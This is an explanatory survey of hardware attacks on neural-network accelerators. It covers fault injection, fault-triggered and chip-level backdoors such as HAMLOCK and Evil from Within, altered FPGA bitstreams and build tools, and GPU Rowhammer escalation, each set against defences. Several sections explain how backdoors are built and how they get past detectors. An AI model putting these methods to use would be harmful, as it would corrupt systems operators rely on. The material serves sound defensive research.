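In *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network Accelerator Pipeline*, Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) simulated an accelerator and flipped one random register bit in each run. They were studying radiation, but a flipped bit has the same effect whatever caused it.

The accelerator multiplies 8-bit inputs by 8-bit weights and adds the products in a 32-bit register called the accumulator. It then divides the sum by a power of two, rounds it and limits the result to the range −128 to 127. If the correct sum is 12,800 and the divisor is 256, the output is 50. A fault that adds 32 to the sum doesn't change the output, because the result still rounds to 50. A fault that adds 16,384 raises the output to 114, and one that adds about a million raises it only to the upper limit of 127. If the next step replaces negative numbers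 with zero and the correct sum is negative, even a large error has no effect after that step as long as the sum stays negative.

An output of 114 instead of 50 then enters the sums of the next layer. Where its weight is 1, the extra 64 changes the next output by 0.25, which rounding usually removes. Where its weight is 100, the next output changes by 25. The model compares its scores at the end. In the handover example, cell B leads cell A by 0.6 to 0.3, so an error must cut that lead by more than 0.3 to change the decision.

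Faults in the accumulator did the most damage, changing the answer of a simple three-layer digit classifier in up to about 25% of cases. For LeNet, a convolutional network, the figure was only 2.5% on the same digits but 30% on harder colour pictures. Jonckers and colleagues attribute LeNet's low figure on the digits to its greater redundancy. They attribute the high figure on the pictures to its lower accuracy there, 70.8% against 98.6% on the digits, which leaves less margin for error. A handover model that works from noisy measurements may have similarly thin margins, although picking the wrong cell usually does little harm when two cells score almost the same.

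### Electromagnetic pulses on a commercial AI chip

The Intel Neural Compute Stick 2 is a USB accelerator for small devices. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) removed its casing and used parts of a 3D printer to position a 1-millimetre coil over the chip. They fired single 160-nanosecond pulses at a sensitive spot, with the coil 0.25 millimetres from the chip's package.

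They tested three image classifiers and fired 256 pulses for each combination of model and timing. After each pulse, the stick classified 512 images. The table gives the share of pulses with each result.

| Model | Timing of pulse | No change | Small change in accuracy | Collapse until reload | Device stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | While computing | 57% | 0.4% | 24% | 19% |
| ResNet-50 | While computing | 48% | 3% | 31% | 19% |
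| VGG-11 | While computing | 25% | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| ResNet-18 | While idle | 68% | 0% | 18% | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | While idle | 54% | 0% | 27% | 20% |
| VGG-11 | While idle | 36% | 23% | 29% | 12% |

In a collapse, accuracy fell from above 70% to below 5% and stayed there until the team reloaded the model. An idle chip has no calculation to disturb, so the pulse must have changed something stored on the device. This may have been the weights, the compiled instructions or the accelerator's settings, but the team could not tell which from the measurements. An electromagnetic pulse can therefore do the same lasting damage as Rowhammer without the attacker running any program on the machine.

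The researchers recorded the full outputs for 22 collapses. In 12 of them the model gave the same answer for every image. A handover model in that state might send every phone to one cell.

The right spot is hard to find. Serious errors occurred mostly where the coil was within about half a millimetre of the package, and pulses fired at 2,750 random positions over an idle stick caused only three clear collapses. An attacker would probably practise on a second unit first. All the results come from one stick, so the sensitive spots might be elsewhere on another.

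### A fault as the trigger of a backdoor

Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that responds to a fault inside the chip instead of a pattern in the input (*Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*). They targeted an ARM Cortex-M4, a common low-cost processor, running small classifiers for digits and colour pictures.

The attacker first practises on an identical board to find a pulse that reliably changes one byte of an intermediate result to a known value, such as 127. Before the operator installs the model, the attacker plants the backdoor in it, either by training the model to link that value to a chosen answer or by editing its weights. Later, someone near the device fires the pulse while the relevant layer is running.

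Electromagnetic pulses produced the intended fault in 5.8% to 34.3% of attempts, depending on the model and the instruction under attack. Brief short circuits of the power supply succeeded in 32.2% of attempts on the input data and in at least 99.9% on the convolutional layers. Whenever the intended fault occurred, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. An attacker can try again after a failed pulse, and in the version with a 13% success rate, the first success came after a median of six attempts.

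The coil must be close to the chip but need not touch it, whereas shorting the supply requires a wire to the board. The researchers added a signal to the code to mark when the target operation began. Without that signal, an attacker would have to work out the timing from the chip's power use or emissions.

Standard backdoor detectors look mainly for triggers in the input. Hommes and colleagues tried four of them. Only one detected the backdoor in the second layer of the digit model, and none detected it in the picture model. Weight checksums would also miss the backdoor if the operator computed them from a model that already contained it.

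The attacker must both tamper with the model in its supply chain and visit the device. Anyone who can tamper with the model could instead choose a trigger in the radio measurements, which requires no visit, so a physical trigger seems worthwhile only against an operator who screens inputs carefully.

### Equipment within an attacker's reach

None of these experiments used network equipment, so the risk to a network has to be judged from where its chips are. Home routers and other customer devices are the most exposed because their owners can open them, work on them for weeks and buy spares to practise on. These devices are also the most likely to contain small processors like the Cortex-M4. But a corrupted model in a home router mainly harms that customer's own connection, though the router could also send false reports to the network.

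Small cells on lamp posts and in roadside cabinets are unattended in public places. An attacker would have to open the housing while the equipment was running and hold a coil within a millimetre of the right chip. Larger cell sites usually have locked cabinets, and a heatsink would sit between the coil and a GPU there. The controllers that run xApps are normally in data centres, where few people could bring in a coil unnoticed.

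An attacker who can open a live cabinet can also unplug the radio, so fault injection makes sense only if the goal is to cause wrong decisions without an obvious outage. However, 12% to 40% of pulses stopped the Intel stick altogether.

### One FPGA tenant disturbing another

An attacker who shares an FPGA with the victim may not need to visit the site. A cloud provider can divide one chip between several customers, or tenants, and keep their circuits apart. The circuits still draw current through the same power wiring, so a sudden surge in current in one tenant's area lowers the voltage in another's.

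Luo and colleagues built this attack on a PYNQ-Z1, a small development board. The attacking tenant knew nothing about the victim's model and could not see its inputs or outputs. The tenant's first circuit was a sensor that measured how far a signal travelled along a chain of gates in a fixed time. The distance shrinks as the voltage falls, and each type of layer in the model left a recognisable pattern in the readings. The second circuit was a set of many small loops that switched on and off as fast as possible, drawing a large current. Cloud providers commonly ban the simplest such loops, but the team added storage elements that let the design pass the automatic checks.

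The victim was an 8-bit digit classifier with 96.17% accuracy. When the sensor detected the second convolutional layer, the loops switched on in bursts of 10 nanoseconds. With 4,500 bursts, accuracy fell by up to 14%, while bursts at random times reduced it much less. The fully connected layers were less affected, probably because a late product often still entered the running total one step later. A few well-chosen bit flips in stored weights can do far more damage than this attack.

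In *Neighbors From Hell*, Boutros, Hall and colleagues (2020) tried the attack on a larger chip, an Intel Stratix 10. They caused faults in test circuits, but an image classifier on the same chip kept its accuracy at its safe clock speed. That speed leaves spare time before each clock tick, so an operator who raised it to get more work out of the chip would lose some of that protection.

Other work shows that the shared power supply is a weakness, though mostly under favourable conditions. *Deep-Dup* (2020) used power-drawing circuits to cause both general damage and errors the attacker chose. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) used a tenant's voltage readings to reconstruct a neighbour's input images, which breaches confidentiality without causing a fault. That experiment relied on a slowed-down victim, an amplified signal and only two tenants.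 These attacks do not carry over directly to the AI-RAN trials, which use GPUs, because GPU customers can run programs but cannot lay out circuits.

### Blinding a malware detector

A fault could also disable a model that protects the computer itself. Processors count internal events such as memory accesses, and a hardware malware detector uses those counts to classify running programs. *Silent Blindness* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues, 2026) simulated 453,174 single faults across 140 versions of such detectors.

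One decision tree normally caught 97.0% of malware, but the worst single fault cut this to 36.9%. A small detector that adds up weighted counts caught no malware after one bit flip. Trees have far more places where a fault can occur, but each fault is less likely to do much harm. Among the detectors with complete results, an average of 5.7% of faults in trees cut the detection rate by at least five percentage points, compared with 14.3% in detectors built on weighted sums.

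About 70% of the faults in trees changed both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate by less than 0.1 points. Most of these faults probably do little harm, but an engineer watching those two rates would not learn that the circuit was damaged.

The simulation kept each fault in place for all 7,400 test samples. A brief pulse, by contrast, might spoil only one reading, and the detector could catch the malware on the next. The team did not inject physical faults, so the results show how much damage a well-placed fault would do but not how easily an attacker could place it.

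Letting ten detectors vote with equal weight reduced the share of harmful faults in 26 of 27 comparisons, but it requires about ten times the circuitry. Protecting only the most important parts of a detector requires less. For the decision tree above, the researchers calculated that protecting 16 of its 115 parts would reduce the worst loss from 60.1 to 3.3 points and add about 35% to the detector's area.

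### Sensors, repeated computation and enclosures

A timing sensor contains a signal path slightly slower than any in the accelerator. When the voltage drops or a clock tick comes early, the sensor's path misses its deadline first, and the chip can discard the result and repeat the computation. Boutros and colleagues discuss such sensors for shared FPGAs, where a voltage drop affects the whole chip. The sensors are less reliable against a narrow coil, which may disturb one corner of the chip without affecting a sensor elsewhere. An operator also cannot add one to a finished GPU.

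Repeating a computation and comparing the results can detect faults from any source, as long as the fault does not affect both runs in the same way. Hommes and colleagues protected the copying of a byte by adding and then subtracting a random number, doing the same with a second random number, and comparing the two results. In 500 attempts, 21.4% of pulses set off the alarm and none got a wrong value past the check. Two well-timed pulses could defeat it, but the researchers' equipment could not fire the second one soon enough.

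The cost is severe for arithmetic. Protecting one multiply-and-add instruction in this way takes ten instructions, so a handover decision that needs 2 milliseconds could take about 20 and miss a 10-millisecond deadline. Jonckers and colleagues recommend a cheaper check, with recomputation only when it fails. One such check adds up the weights in each column of a layer's matrix to give an extra row, c. If the layer computes outputs y from inputs x, then before any rounding

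y₁ + y₂ + … + yₘ = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

A wrong product on the left almost always breaks the equality. The check also detects weights that changed after the software computed c, but not errors in the inputs or in the steps after the sum. For a layer with 100 outputs, the extra row adds about 1% to the number of multiplications.

The Intel stick does not let software read back its weights, so Kučerák and colleagues suggest regularly running a few images with known answers and reloading the model if an answer changes. A network operator could do the same with stored measurements. This should catch most collapses, but not small errors that leave the test answers unchanged. A timer that restarts the device when it stops responding handles the remaining serious failures.

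A solid housing with a switch that cuts the power when someone opens it would protect street equipment from attacks that need a coil or wire close to the chip. It would protect a home router much less, because the owner has time to defeat the switch. With home routers, it is safer for the operator not to let any decision that affects other subscribers depend on a model in a customer's device.

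## Malicious circuits added during design or manufacture

Locked housings and voltage sensors protect a chip once an operator has installed it, but a hardware trojan is already inside by then.

### Who handles a chip before the operator

An AI accelerator begins as source code that describes its circuits. Its designers rarely write all of this code and license finished blocks, called IP cores, from other companies. A whole accelerator can be one such block inside a larger chip. Design software translates the code into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and their connections, and then arranges the gates on the silicon. The layout usually goes to an outside factory, called a foundry. A packaging company then mounts the bare chip, wires it to its pins and seals it.

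*Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) lists the parties who could insert a trojan: the designer, the supplier of a licensed block, someone who intercepts the design files in transit, and the foundry. Often, one dishonest party is enough to insert it. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) adds the design software, which could tamper with an FPGA's configuration file while generating it. A packaging company could hardly add gates to the finished silicon it receives, but it could substitute another chip or hide an extra one in the package.

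Tampering this early is difficult because the maker of a general-purpose accelerator usually does not know which model the buyer will run, and that model may not exist yet. To force a wrong handover, the malicious circuit must find the handover decision among a very large number of multiplications.

### Trigger and payload

A trojan has a trigger, which determines when the trojan acts, and a payload, which does the damage. In the handover example, the trigger might be a circuit that checks whether a phone has reported a signal strength of exactly 0.731, and the payload might add 1 to cell A's score. The chip works normally on every other report.

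The trigger can also be a counter that fires after a million inferences, or a circuit that fires once several events have occurred in a fixed order. Besides changing the chip's answers, payloads can leak data or stop the chip.

### HAMLOCK: half in the model, half in the chip

An ordinary backdoor is entirely in a model's weights, whether the attacker added it by flipping bits or by poisoning the training data. The model gives the wrong answer when the trigger appears, so a defender can look for that behaviour before installing the model. With HAMLOCK, the model only produces a signal when the trigger appears, and the hardware then produces the wrong answer.

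The attacker first changes one unit in the model's first layer so that it responds only to the trigger. The trigger in the experiments was a 3-by-3-pixel square. The attacker sets the unit's weights to zero outside that square and chooses the signs of the remaining weights so that the trigger produces the largest possible sum. The attacker then adjusts the unit's offset to keep the sum below zero for ordinary inputs.

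Suppose the trigger sets four inputs to 1, 0, 1 and 0. The attacker sets the unit's weights to 1, −1, 1 and −1 and its offset to −1.5. The trigger produces 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5. Ordinary inputs of 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4 produce 0.4 − 1.5 = −1.1. A circuit can tell the two cases apart by reading only the sign bit.

When the sign bit shows a positive number, the second circuit increases the exponent of the score that the attacker wants to win. Adding 10 to the exponent multiplies the score by 1,024. If cell A scores 0.3 and cell B scores 0.6, this raises A's score to about 307, so the phone stays in A, the crowded cell.

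The altered model still gives the right answer on a clean chip when the trigger is present, because one odd unit hardly affects the rest of the network. The circuit has no reliable signal to read if the model is unaltered. A second version spreads the signal over three units in different layers, and the circuit activates only if all three produce unusually large values.

Amgain and colleagues tested the attack on four sets of images, including handwritten digits and traffic signs. With the trojan active, the one-unit version succeeded on every triggered image and the three-unit version on 93% to 100%. Accuracy on normal images fell by at most 2.8 percentage points. Without the trojan, the altered models assigned at most 0.6% of triggered images to the attacker's chosen class.

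The circuits increased chip area by at most 0.10%. They increased power use by up to 3.39% on one very small accelerator and by 0.05% or less on the other two. These figures come from design software for a 45-nanometre process, and the team did not report building a chip.

#### What the detectors missed

The team tested six detectors, including IBD-PSC and TED, which look for suspicious inputs by examining how a model responds to them. A detector's score here is the probability that it ranks a triggered image as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Both detectors scored 0.89 or more on an ordinary backdoor with a similar square trigger, but between 0.47 and 0.51 on HAMLOCK.

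Neural Cleanse and MNTD, which inspect the model as a whole, also missed HAMLOCK every time. STRIP and BBCaL, which use only inputs and outputs, missed it on nearly every test. But all four also largely missed the ordinary backdoor, so their failure is weak evidence that splitting the attack made it harder to find.

IBD-PSC and TED were tested on the model without the malicious chip, when it was giving correct answers. Only STRIP and BBCaL were also tested with the trojan active. It is therefore still unclear whether a better detector would detect the attack on a working device.

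Further training did not remove the signal. The one-unit version still succeeded every time and the three-unit version at least 89.5% of the time, even when the defender trained on examples of the attack. The model already classified those examples correctly, so training had no error to correct.

HAMLOCK requires control of the chip and a chance to edit the model. A chip maker may be able to meet both conditions, because it often supplies the software that converts a model for its hardware, and that software could make the edit. Like the bit-flip backdoors, the attack suits images better than network measurements. A small colour square used as a trigger contains 27 numbers, but one phone may contribute only a few inputs to a handover model, so ordinary phone reports are more likely than ordinary images to resemble the trigger by accident.

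### Replacing weights inside the chip

*Evil from Within* makes the trojan programmable, so the attacker doesn't need to know the model in advance. The attacker hides an empty store for replacement weights in the accelerator during design or manufacture. Later, someone extracts the model from a device in use, works out which weights to change and loads the new values into the store.

Warnecke and colleagues built such a trojan into a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx and ran it on an FPGA board. The accelerator reads weights from main memory in batches. The trojan compares the memory address of each batch with a stored list, and when one matches, it substitutes the attacker's weights as they enter the buffer on the chip. The copy in main memory never changes, so the weight checksums that expose Rowhammer attacks would not detect the substitution.

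The store is small, so the team searched for a backdoor that needed very few changes. One method changed only two weights, but by so much that it altered the scale factor that quantised weights share, and 43,739 stored numbers differed from the original after quantisation. A method that favoured smaller changes altered seven weights and left the others unchanged.

On the board, the team changed 30 weights. The model then classified stop signs with the trigger, a patch covering 6.25% of the image, as right-of-way signs in 78.15% of cases. Accuracy on normal signs stayed at around 94%, the same as for the clean quantised model. The trojan added 0.24% to the circuitry and no delay.

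The attacker needs access twice, first in the supply chain and then to the device in use. Frequent retraining by the network operator would make the second step harder, since a new model may need new replacement weights. But Warnecke and colleagues found that their backdoors kept a high success rate after 20 rounds of light retraining, so small updates may not be enough.

### Two other designs

An older proposal, *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Sadi, Talukder and colleagues, 2021), requires no knowledge of the model's weights. It adds one fixed pattern to every image after any checks at the camera. The pattern was at most 5% as strong as the image, yet it changed the answers of four well-known classifiers on 84% to 91% of 50,000 images. Random noise of the same strength had little effect.

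The method relies on a property of weighted sums:

w(x + n) = wx + wn

Here x is the input, n is the pattern and w is a weight. The attacker places rows of the pattern between rows of the image in memory and makes the chip use each row of weights twice. This gives the same result as adding the pattern directly, but doubles the computation in the first layer.

In the experiment, however, a script with administrator rights, not a trojan circuit, altered the program before a simulated accelerator ran it. Sadi and colleagues proposed a hardware trojan only as another way to start the attack. An operator would also probably notice if a model suddenly changed most of its answers.

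In *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, Raptis, Kling and colleagues (2025) built their trojan on an FPGA. A spiking neural network passes information as brief pulses, called spikes, and uses little power because a unit is active only when it spikes. The trojan monitors one unit for a rare sequence of spikes. When the sequence appears, the trojan makes that unit spike at every time step, and continues to do so for all later inputs.

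The attacker finds the input by starting from random values and adjusting them until the chosen unit produces the sequence, which took about two minutes in one simulation. On the FPGA, the accuracy of a model that recognised the four suits of playing cards fell from 85% to 25%, because it classified every card as hearts. The trojan added 0.138% to the logic and 0.028% to power use. The AI-RAN trials use GPUs, so the result matters to networks mainly as evidence that one faulty unit can disable a whole model.

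| Design | What the attacker needs besides the chip | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMLOCK (Amgain and colleagues) | A chance to edit the model | Circuit design, no built chip reported | Chosen answer on 93–100% of triggered images |
| Evil from Within (Warnecke and colleagues) | The model's weights and later access to the device | Working FPGA | Chosen answer on 78% of triggered images |
| Fixed pattern (Sadi and colleagues) | The type of task | Simulation, started by software | 84–91% of answers changed |
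| Spiking trojan (Raptis and colleagues) | The trained model and control of how it maps to the chip | Working FPGA | Accuracy from 85% to 25% |

### Why ordinary tests miss the trigger

Suppose a trojan fires only when 32 independent bits all have particular values, and each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The chance that a random test sets it off is

1 / 2³² = 1 / 4,294,967,296

or about one in 4.3 billion. After N random tests, the chance of having set it off at least once is

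1 − (1 − 2⁻³²)^N

A billion random tests have a 21% chance of setting off a 32-bit trigger. To reach 95%, a tester needs about 12.9 billion, which would take 149 days at 1,000 tests a second. With a 64-bit trigger, the same search would take 4.3 billion times as long. The tester also has to notice the wrong answer. If the trigger is a counter, no choice of inputs will set it off before it reaches its limit.

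Engineers can do better than random testing by generating inputs that exercise rarely used parts of a circuit, but this normally requires the netlist, which a buyer does not have. Raptis and colleagues considered searching with the trained model instead. They estimated that full coverage would take about 18.3 million inputs for a network of 1,790 units and triggers of up to ten time steps. At two minutes per input, a single computer would need about 70 years to generate them. A defender could shorten the search by concentrating on the units whose failure does the most harm.

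### Looking for the circuit itself

The most direct check is to compare a suspect chip with one known to be clean, often called a golden chip. This can work if a foundry altered only some batches. If the designer or the supplier of a licensed block inserted the trojan, every copy contains it, so no golden chip exists.

A laboratory can instead remove the chip's package, photograph the silicon layer by layer with an electron microscope and reconstruct the netlist. This destroys the sample and requires expensive equipment, and an engineer must still recognise a few malicious gates in an unfamiliar design. In chips made of many identical units, an altered unit may stand out, but an attacker could add the same circuit to every unit and activate only one.

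Side-channel measurement can look for extra circuitry without damaging the chip. Engineers record the chip's power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions, and usually compare the readings with those from a golden chip. HAMLOCK's one-unit circuit draws 0.008 milliwatts, which is 1.14% of the power of the smallest accelerator in the study and 0.004% of the power of the largest. If healthy chips of the same design differ by a few percent, measuring total power would not reveal the circuit in either accelerator. Measuring a small area of the chip might work better, since the trigger circuit runs all the time.

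Amgain and colleagues call their trojan undetectable by such methods, but they argued this from its size and did not test it. *Evil from Within* also makes arguments about hardware detection but reports no measured detection rate. The low overheads make these trojans difficult to detect, but do not prove that a well-equipped laboratory would miss them.

#### Formal and AI-assisted verification

Formal verification proves mathematically that a design obeys a rule for every possible input, so a rare trigger can't hide a trojan that breaks the rule. A useful rule for an accelerator would be that every weight in the chip's buffer equals the weight the chip read from main memory. The trojan in *Evil from Within* breaks that rule, so a complete check of the altered design should expose it.

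The verifier needs the source code, the right rule and enough computing power for a large design. Buyers seldom receive the source code, so the supplier would have to do the checking, which does not help if the supplier is dishonest. A proof about the source code also does not cover changes a foundry makes later.

Language models can reduce the labour of security verification. The survey *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan et al., 2026) describes tools that identify what needs protection, propose threats, and write tests and formal rules. Engineers then run the results through simulators and proof tools, because a model can write a rule that is wrong or checks nothing useful.

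The survey includes a trial on NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source accelerator. An automated system examined the block that receives configuration commands and sent it 31 of them. The block forwarded 30 without checking whether the sender had permission, and the other went to an unused address. The missing check causes harm only if the surrounding chip lets untrusted programs reach that block. The trial shows that AI can help find hardware weaknesses when the source is available, but it did not include a hidden trojan.

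#### What an operator can do

An operator without access to the chip's design can run the same quantised model on an ordinary processor and compare the answers. This should work against both HAMLOCK and *Evil from Within*, because both attacks cause wrong answers only on the malicious chip, but the comparison has to include an input that carries the trigger. Rechecking a random 1% of handover decisions gives a 1% chance of catching a single attack and a 63% chance of catching at least one of a hundred attacks. Rechecking every decision would give up much of the benefit of the accelerator, although a small model may run fast enough to make this acceptable.

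In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers behind HAMLOCK, recommends inspecting finished silicon and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs. An independent monitor would be safer than one on the same chip, which may come from the same untrusted supply chain. Against the attack in *Evil from Within*, the operator could shuffle the order in which weights enter the chip so that the trojan could not find the ones it needs to replace.

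### Demonstrations and incidents

Researchers developed all four attacks. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has observed widespread incidents involving deep-learning accelerators. As evidence that the threat is realistic, they cite a 2012 report of a backdoor in a military-grade FPGA and a 2019 attack on Cisco's secure-boot hardware. These cases support the general concern about hidden access to chips, but neither involved a neural network, and in the Cisco case researchers altered an FPGA's configuration after manufacture.

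### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

The best-known public allegation about an AI chip concerns the H20, which Nvidia developed for China to comply with US export rules. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip, as Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*.

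The regulator pointed to calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it also said that unnamed American AI experts considered Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely to be mature. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator asked the company for an explanation and supporting material under laws on network security, data security and personal information.

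Nvidia denied that its chips contain anything that would let someone control them remotely. In a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company also opposed adding such functions in future. It argued that criminals could exploit a built-in kill switch, and cited the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip from 1993 with a backdoor for official access. Researchers found serious flaws in that chip. Nvidia distinguished hardware controls from optional software that a customer can turn off.

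The public evidence does not establish a backdoor. Published accounts of the regulator's statement identify no circuit, hidden command or test result. The lawmakers' proposal, the Chip Security Act of May 2025, would require mechanisms to detect smuggling, which implies that its sponsors did not think existing chips had adequate ones. Outsiders also cannot fully check Nvidia's denial without the chip's design. A remote shutdown function would need some way to receive a command, so a buyer could look for signs of one in the host computer's network traffic, but an unused function might produce no such signs.

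China still discouraged companies from using the chip. By 12 August 2025, authorities had sent notices to a range of companies, with the strongest warnings against using the H20 for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). More recently, debate in the United States has turned to whether the government is doing enough to keep advanced chips out of China. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that has intensified that debate, which is separate from the question of whether the chips contain a backdoor.

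## Reconfiguring AI hardware or taking it over for other work

To put a trojan in an ordinary chip, someone has to tamper with it before delivery. An FPGA takes its circuits from a file that the operator loads, so anyone who can alter that file can add a trojan after delivery.

People often confuse reconfiguring an AI chip with taking over its server or hijacking the hardware for other work. In the handover example, an attacker who reconfigures the chip could add a circuit that raises cell A's score. An attacker who takes over the server needs no new circuit, because they can use its software to replace the model, the measurements or the commands to the base station. Someone who hijacks the hardware to mine cryptocurrency may have no interest in handovers, although the mining could slow the radio software on a shared machine.

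### How a file becomes a circuit

An FPGA contains thousands of small memories called lookup tables, each of which does the job of a few logic gates. A table with two inputs has four entries, one each for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the entries are 0, 0, 0 and 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the table acts as an AND gate. Changing the two middle entries to 1 turns it into an OR gate. Other bits in the configuration file set the switches that connect the tables.

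Engineers call an FPGA's configuration file a bitstream. Most FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off, so at each start they load the bitstream from a memory beside the chip or from another processor.

An altered bitstream can change a neural-network accelerator's arithmetic, its final scores, or its weights if the design keeps them on the chip. It could also add a circuit like Warnecke and colleagues' weight-swapping trojan to equipment already in service.

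### Altering a finished file

An attacker can add to a design without understanding all of it. Puschner, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Patching FPGAs*, used an open-source database to translate a finished bitstream into a list of components and connections. They fitted a new circuit into unused parts of the chip, then changed only the bits it needed. The attacker needs a copy of the bitstream, perhaps from an intercepted update, and a way to load the altered version.

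The team tested the method on OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, not on a neural network. The circuits they added recorded internal signals, leaked an encryption key and replaced instructions on their way to the processor. They used OpenTitan's source code to find the right signals, so the attack would be harder for someone with only the bitstream.

In the Cisco attack mentioned earlier, the researchers had to change only the settings of the FPGA's input and output pins, according to the same paper.

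### Altering the tool that builds the file

In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) inserted their trojan before the bitstream was generated. They modified FINN, an open-source tool that turns a trained network into an FPGA accelerator with a separate circuit for each layer. The modified tool added a counter to the last layer, which produces the scores. From the fifth image onwards, a second circuit added 255 to the score of one class.

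On a PYNQ-Z1 board, the attack cut the accuracy of a ten-class picture classifier from 84.19% to 10.00%, the result of giving the same answer every time. It cut a digit classifier's accuracy from 92.96% to 10.12%. The weights were unchanged and the speed stayed about the same. The attacker needed access only to the build tool, not to the model or its training data.

Another version acted only on every fifth image. The picture classifier's accuracy should then be about 0.8 × 84.2 + 0.2 × 10 = 69.4%. An attacker could choose a longer interval to make the loss harder to notice.

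FINN's own check missed the trojan because it runs a single input and resets the circuit each time, so the counter never reaches five. Running a few hundred inputs without a reset would expose this trojan, but not one that triggers only on the millionth input. The added circuits increased lookup table use by up to 6.71% in the digit model and 2.50% in the larger picture model. An engineer could look for such a difference by rebuilding the accelerator with a separately obtained copy of the tool.

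### What signing and encryption prevent

To sign a bitstream, its maker computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and processes it with a secret key. The FPGA uses a matching public key to check the signature before it starts the circuit. If anyone changes the file, its hash no longer matches and the chip rejects it. Encryption hides the design, which makes it harder for an attacker to find a place to add a circuit. Neither method would stop FINN-Tro, because the operator would sign and encrypt a file that already contained the trojan.

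Researchers have broken both protections on widely used chips. In 2020 Maik Ender, Amir Moradi and Christof Paar published Starbleed, an attack on the bitstream encryption of Xilinx 7-Series chips. CASA, a cybersecurity research centre in Bochum, reported that an attacker could use it to insert hardware trojans, in some cases remotely. The flaw is in the silicon, so the only way to remove it is to replace the chip.

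*JustSTART* (2024) describes how to bypass the signature check on Xilinx's newer UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips. An altered bitstream contained commands that started the chip without running the check, even on chips set to require a signature. At the time, the only countermeasure was to permanently set the chip to accept only encrypted bitstreams. Operators of these chips therefore need encryption even if the design is not secret.

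Checking the file at start-up also does not catch later changes. On some FPGAs, a running circuit can rewrite part of the configuration through an internal port. Puschner and colleagues cite work that used this port to assemble a trojan from a design that looked harmless when the chip loaded it.

### Firmware

A GPU has fixed circuits, but it also runs firmware, the software that starts the device and manages its resources. Malicious firmware could set an unsafe voltage, hide errors from the operator or let one customer read another's memory. If the device stores its own firmware, reinstalling the server's operating system does not remove the malicious firmware.

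Signatures protect firmware in the same way as bitstreams, but an old firmware version still has a valid signature after someone finds a flaw in that version. The device must therefore also block downgrades to versions with known flaws.

The public evidence on firmware comes mostly from devices other than AI chips. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites Thunderspy, an attack on the controllers that connect external devices to a computer. Those controllers did not verify their firmware, so an attacker with physical access could replace it and bypass security checks.

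In the GPUThor experiments, Lin and colleagues used a maintenance tool to rewrite a small memory on their RTX A6000 so that the card would not retire faulty memory rows between tests. This was not an attack, since the card was their own, but it suggests that an intruder with administrator rights could interfere with a card's record of its faults.

### From a page table to the host computer

GPUBreach uses Rowhammer to take control of a computer through its GPU. Each program on a GPU has its own set of memory addresses, and a page table translates them into physical locations. The GPU keeps these tables in the same memory as its users' data.

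Suppose a program's page 3 is in block 8 of memory. The table entry contains 8, which is 01000 in binary. Flipping the first digit gives 11000, or 24, so the program now reads block 24 whenever it accesses page 3. Block 24 may belong to another user. If it contains one of the attacker's page tables, the attacker can write new entries there and reach any block in the GPU's memory.

The researchers worked out how Nvidia's driver places page tables, then steered one table onto a weak memory cell and a second to where the first table's corrupted entry would point. On an RTX A6000 they found 34 bit flips in six memory banks, nine of them suitable for the attack. Finding a suitable flip took about three hours on average, and taking over GPU memory then took less than 20 seconds.

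With this access, they recovered another program's secret encryption key in 44 of 1,000 attempts, although each key was in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds. They also replaced one instruction in the Nvidia library that does matrix arithmetic. This lowered the accuracy of five image classifiers from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1% and changed their running time by less than 7%. As with the earlier bit flip in a code library, a weight checksum would not detect the change.

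The researchers then attacked the host from the GPU. The GPU and its driver exchange messages through an area of the host's memory, so an IOMMU, which limits the memory a device can reach, has to leave that area open. The driver copied messages from this area without checking the length the GPU supplied. The researchers entered a false length, which made the driver overwrite its own data, and they used this to gain full administrator rights. They assumed that the attacker had already learned certain memory addresses by other means.

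An operator can fix an unchecked length with a driver update but cannot repair weak memory cells. The researchers recommend that the driver check everything it receives from the GPU and keep page tables away from user data.

#### With error correction on

The GPUBreach experiments assumed that ECC was off. To show that this was realistic, Lin and colleagues report that two unnamed cloud providers rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. Two providers are too few to show how common this setting is, but customers cannot assume that ECC is on.

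GPUThor later made that assumption unnecessary. When ECC detects an error it cannot correct, the card takes about 10 milliseconds to stop every program, and during that time a program can still use a corrupted page-table entry. Of the 94 uncorrectable errors that Lin and colleagues produced on an A6000, 26 were in a useful position, as was the single silent error. Finding a suitable group of bit flips took about four days, and gaining control of GPU memory then took less than two minutes.

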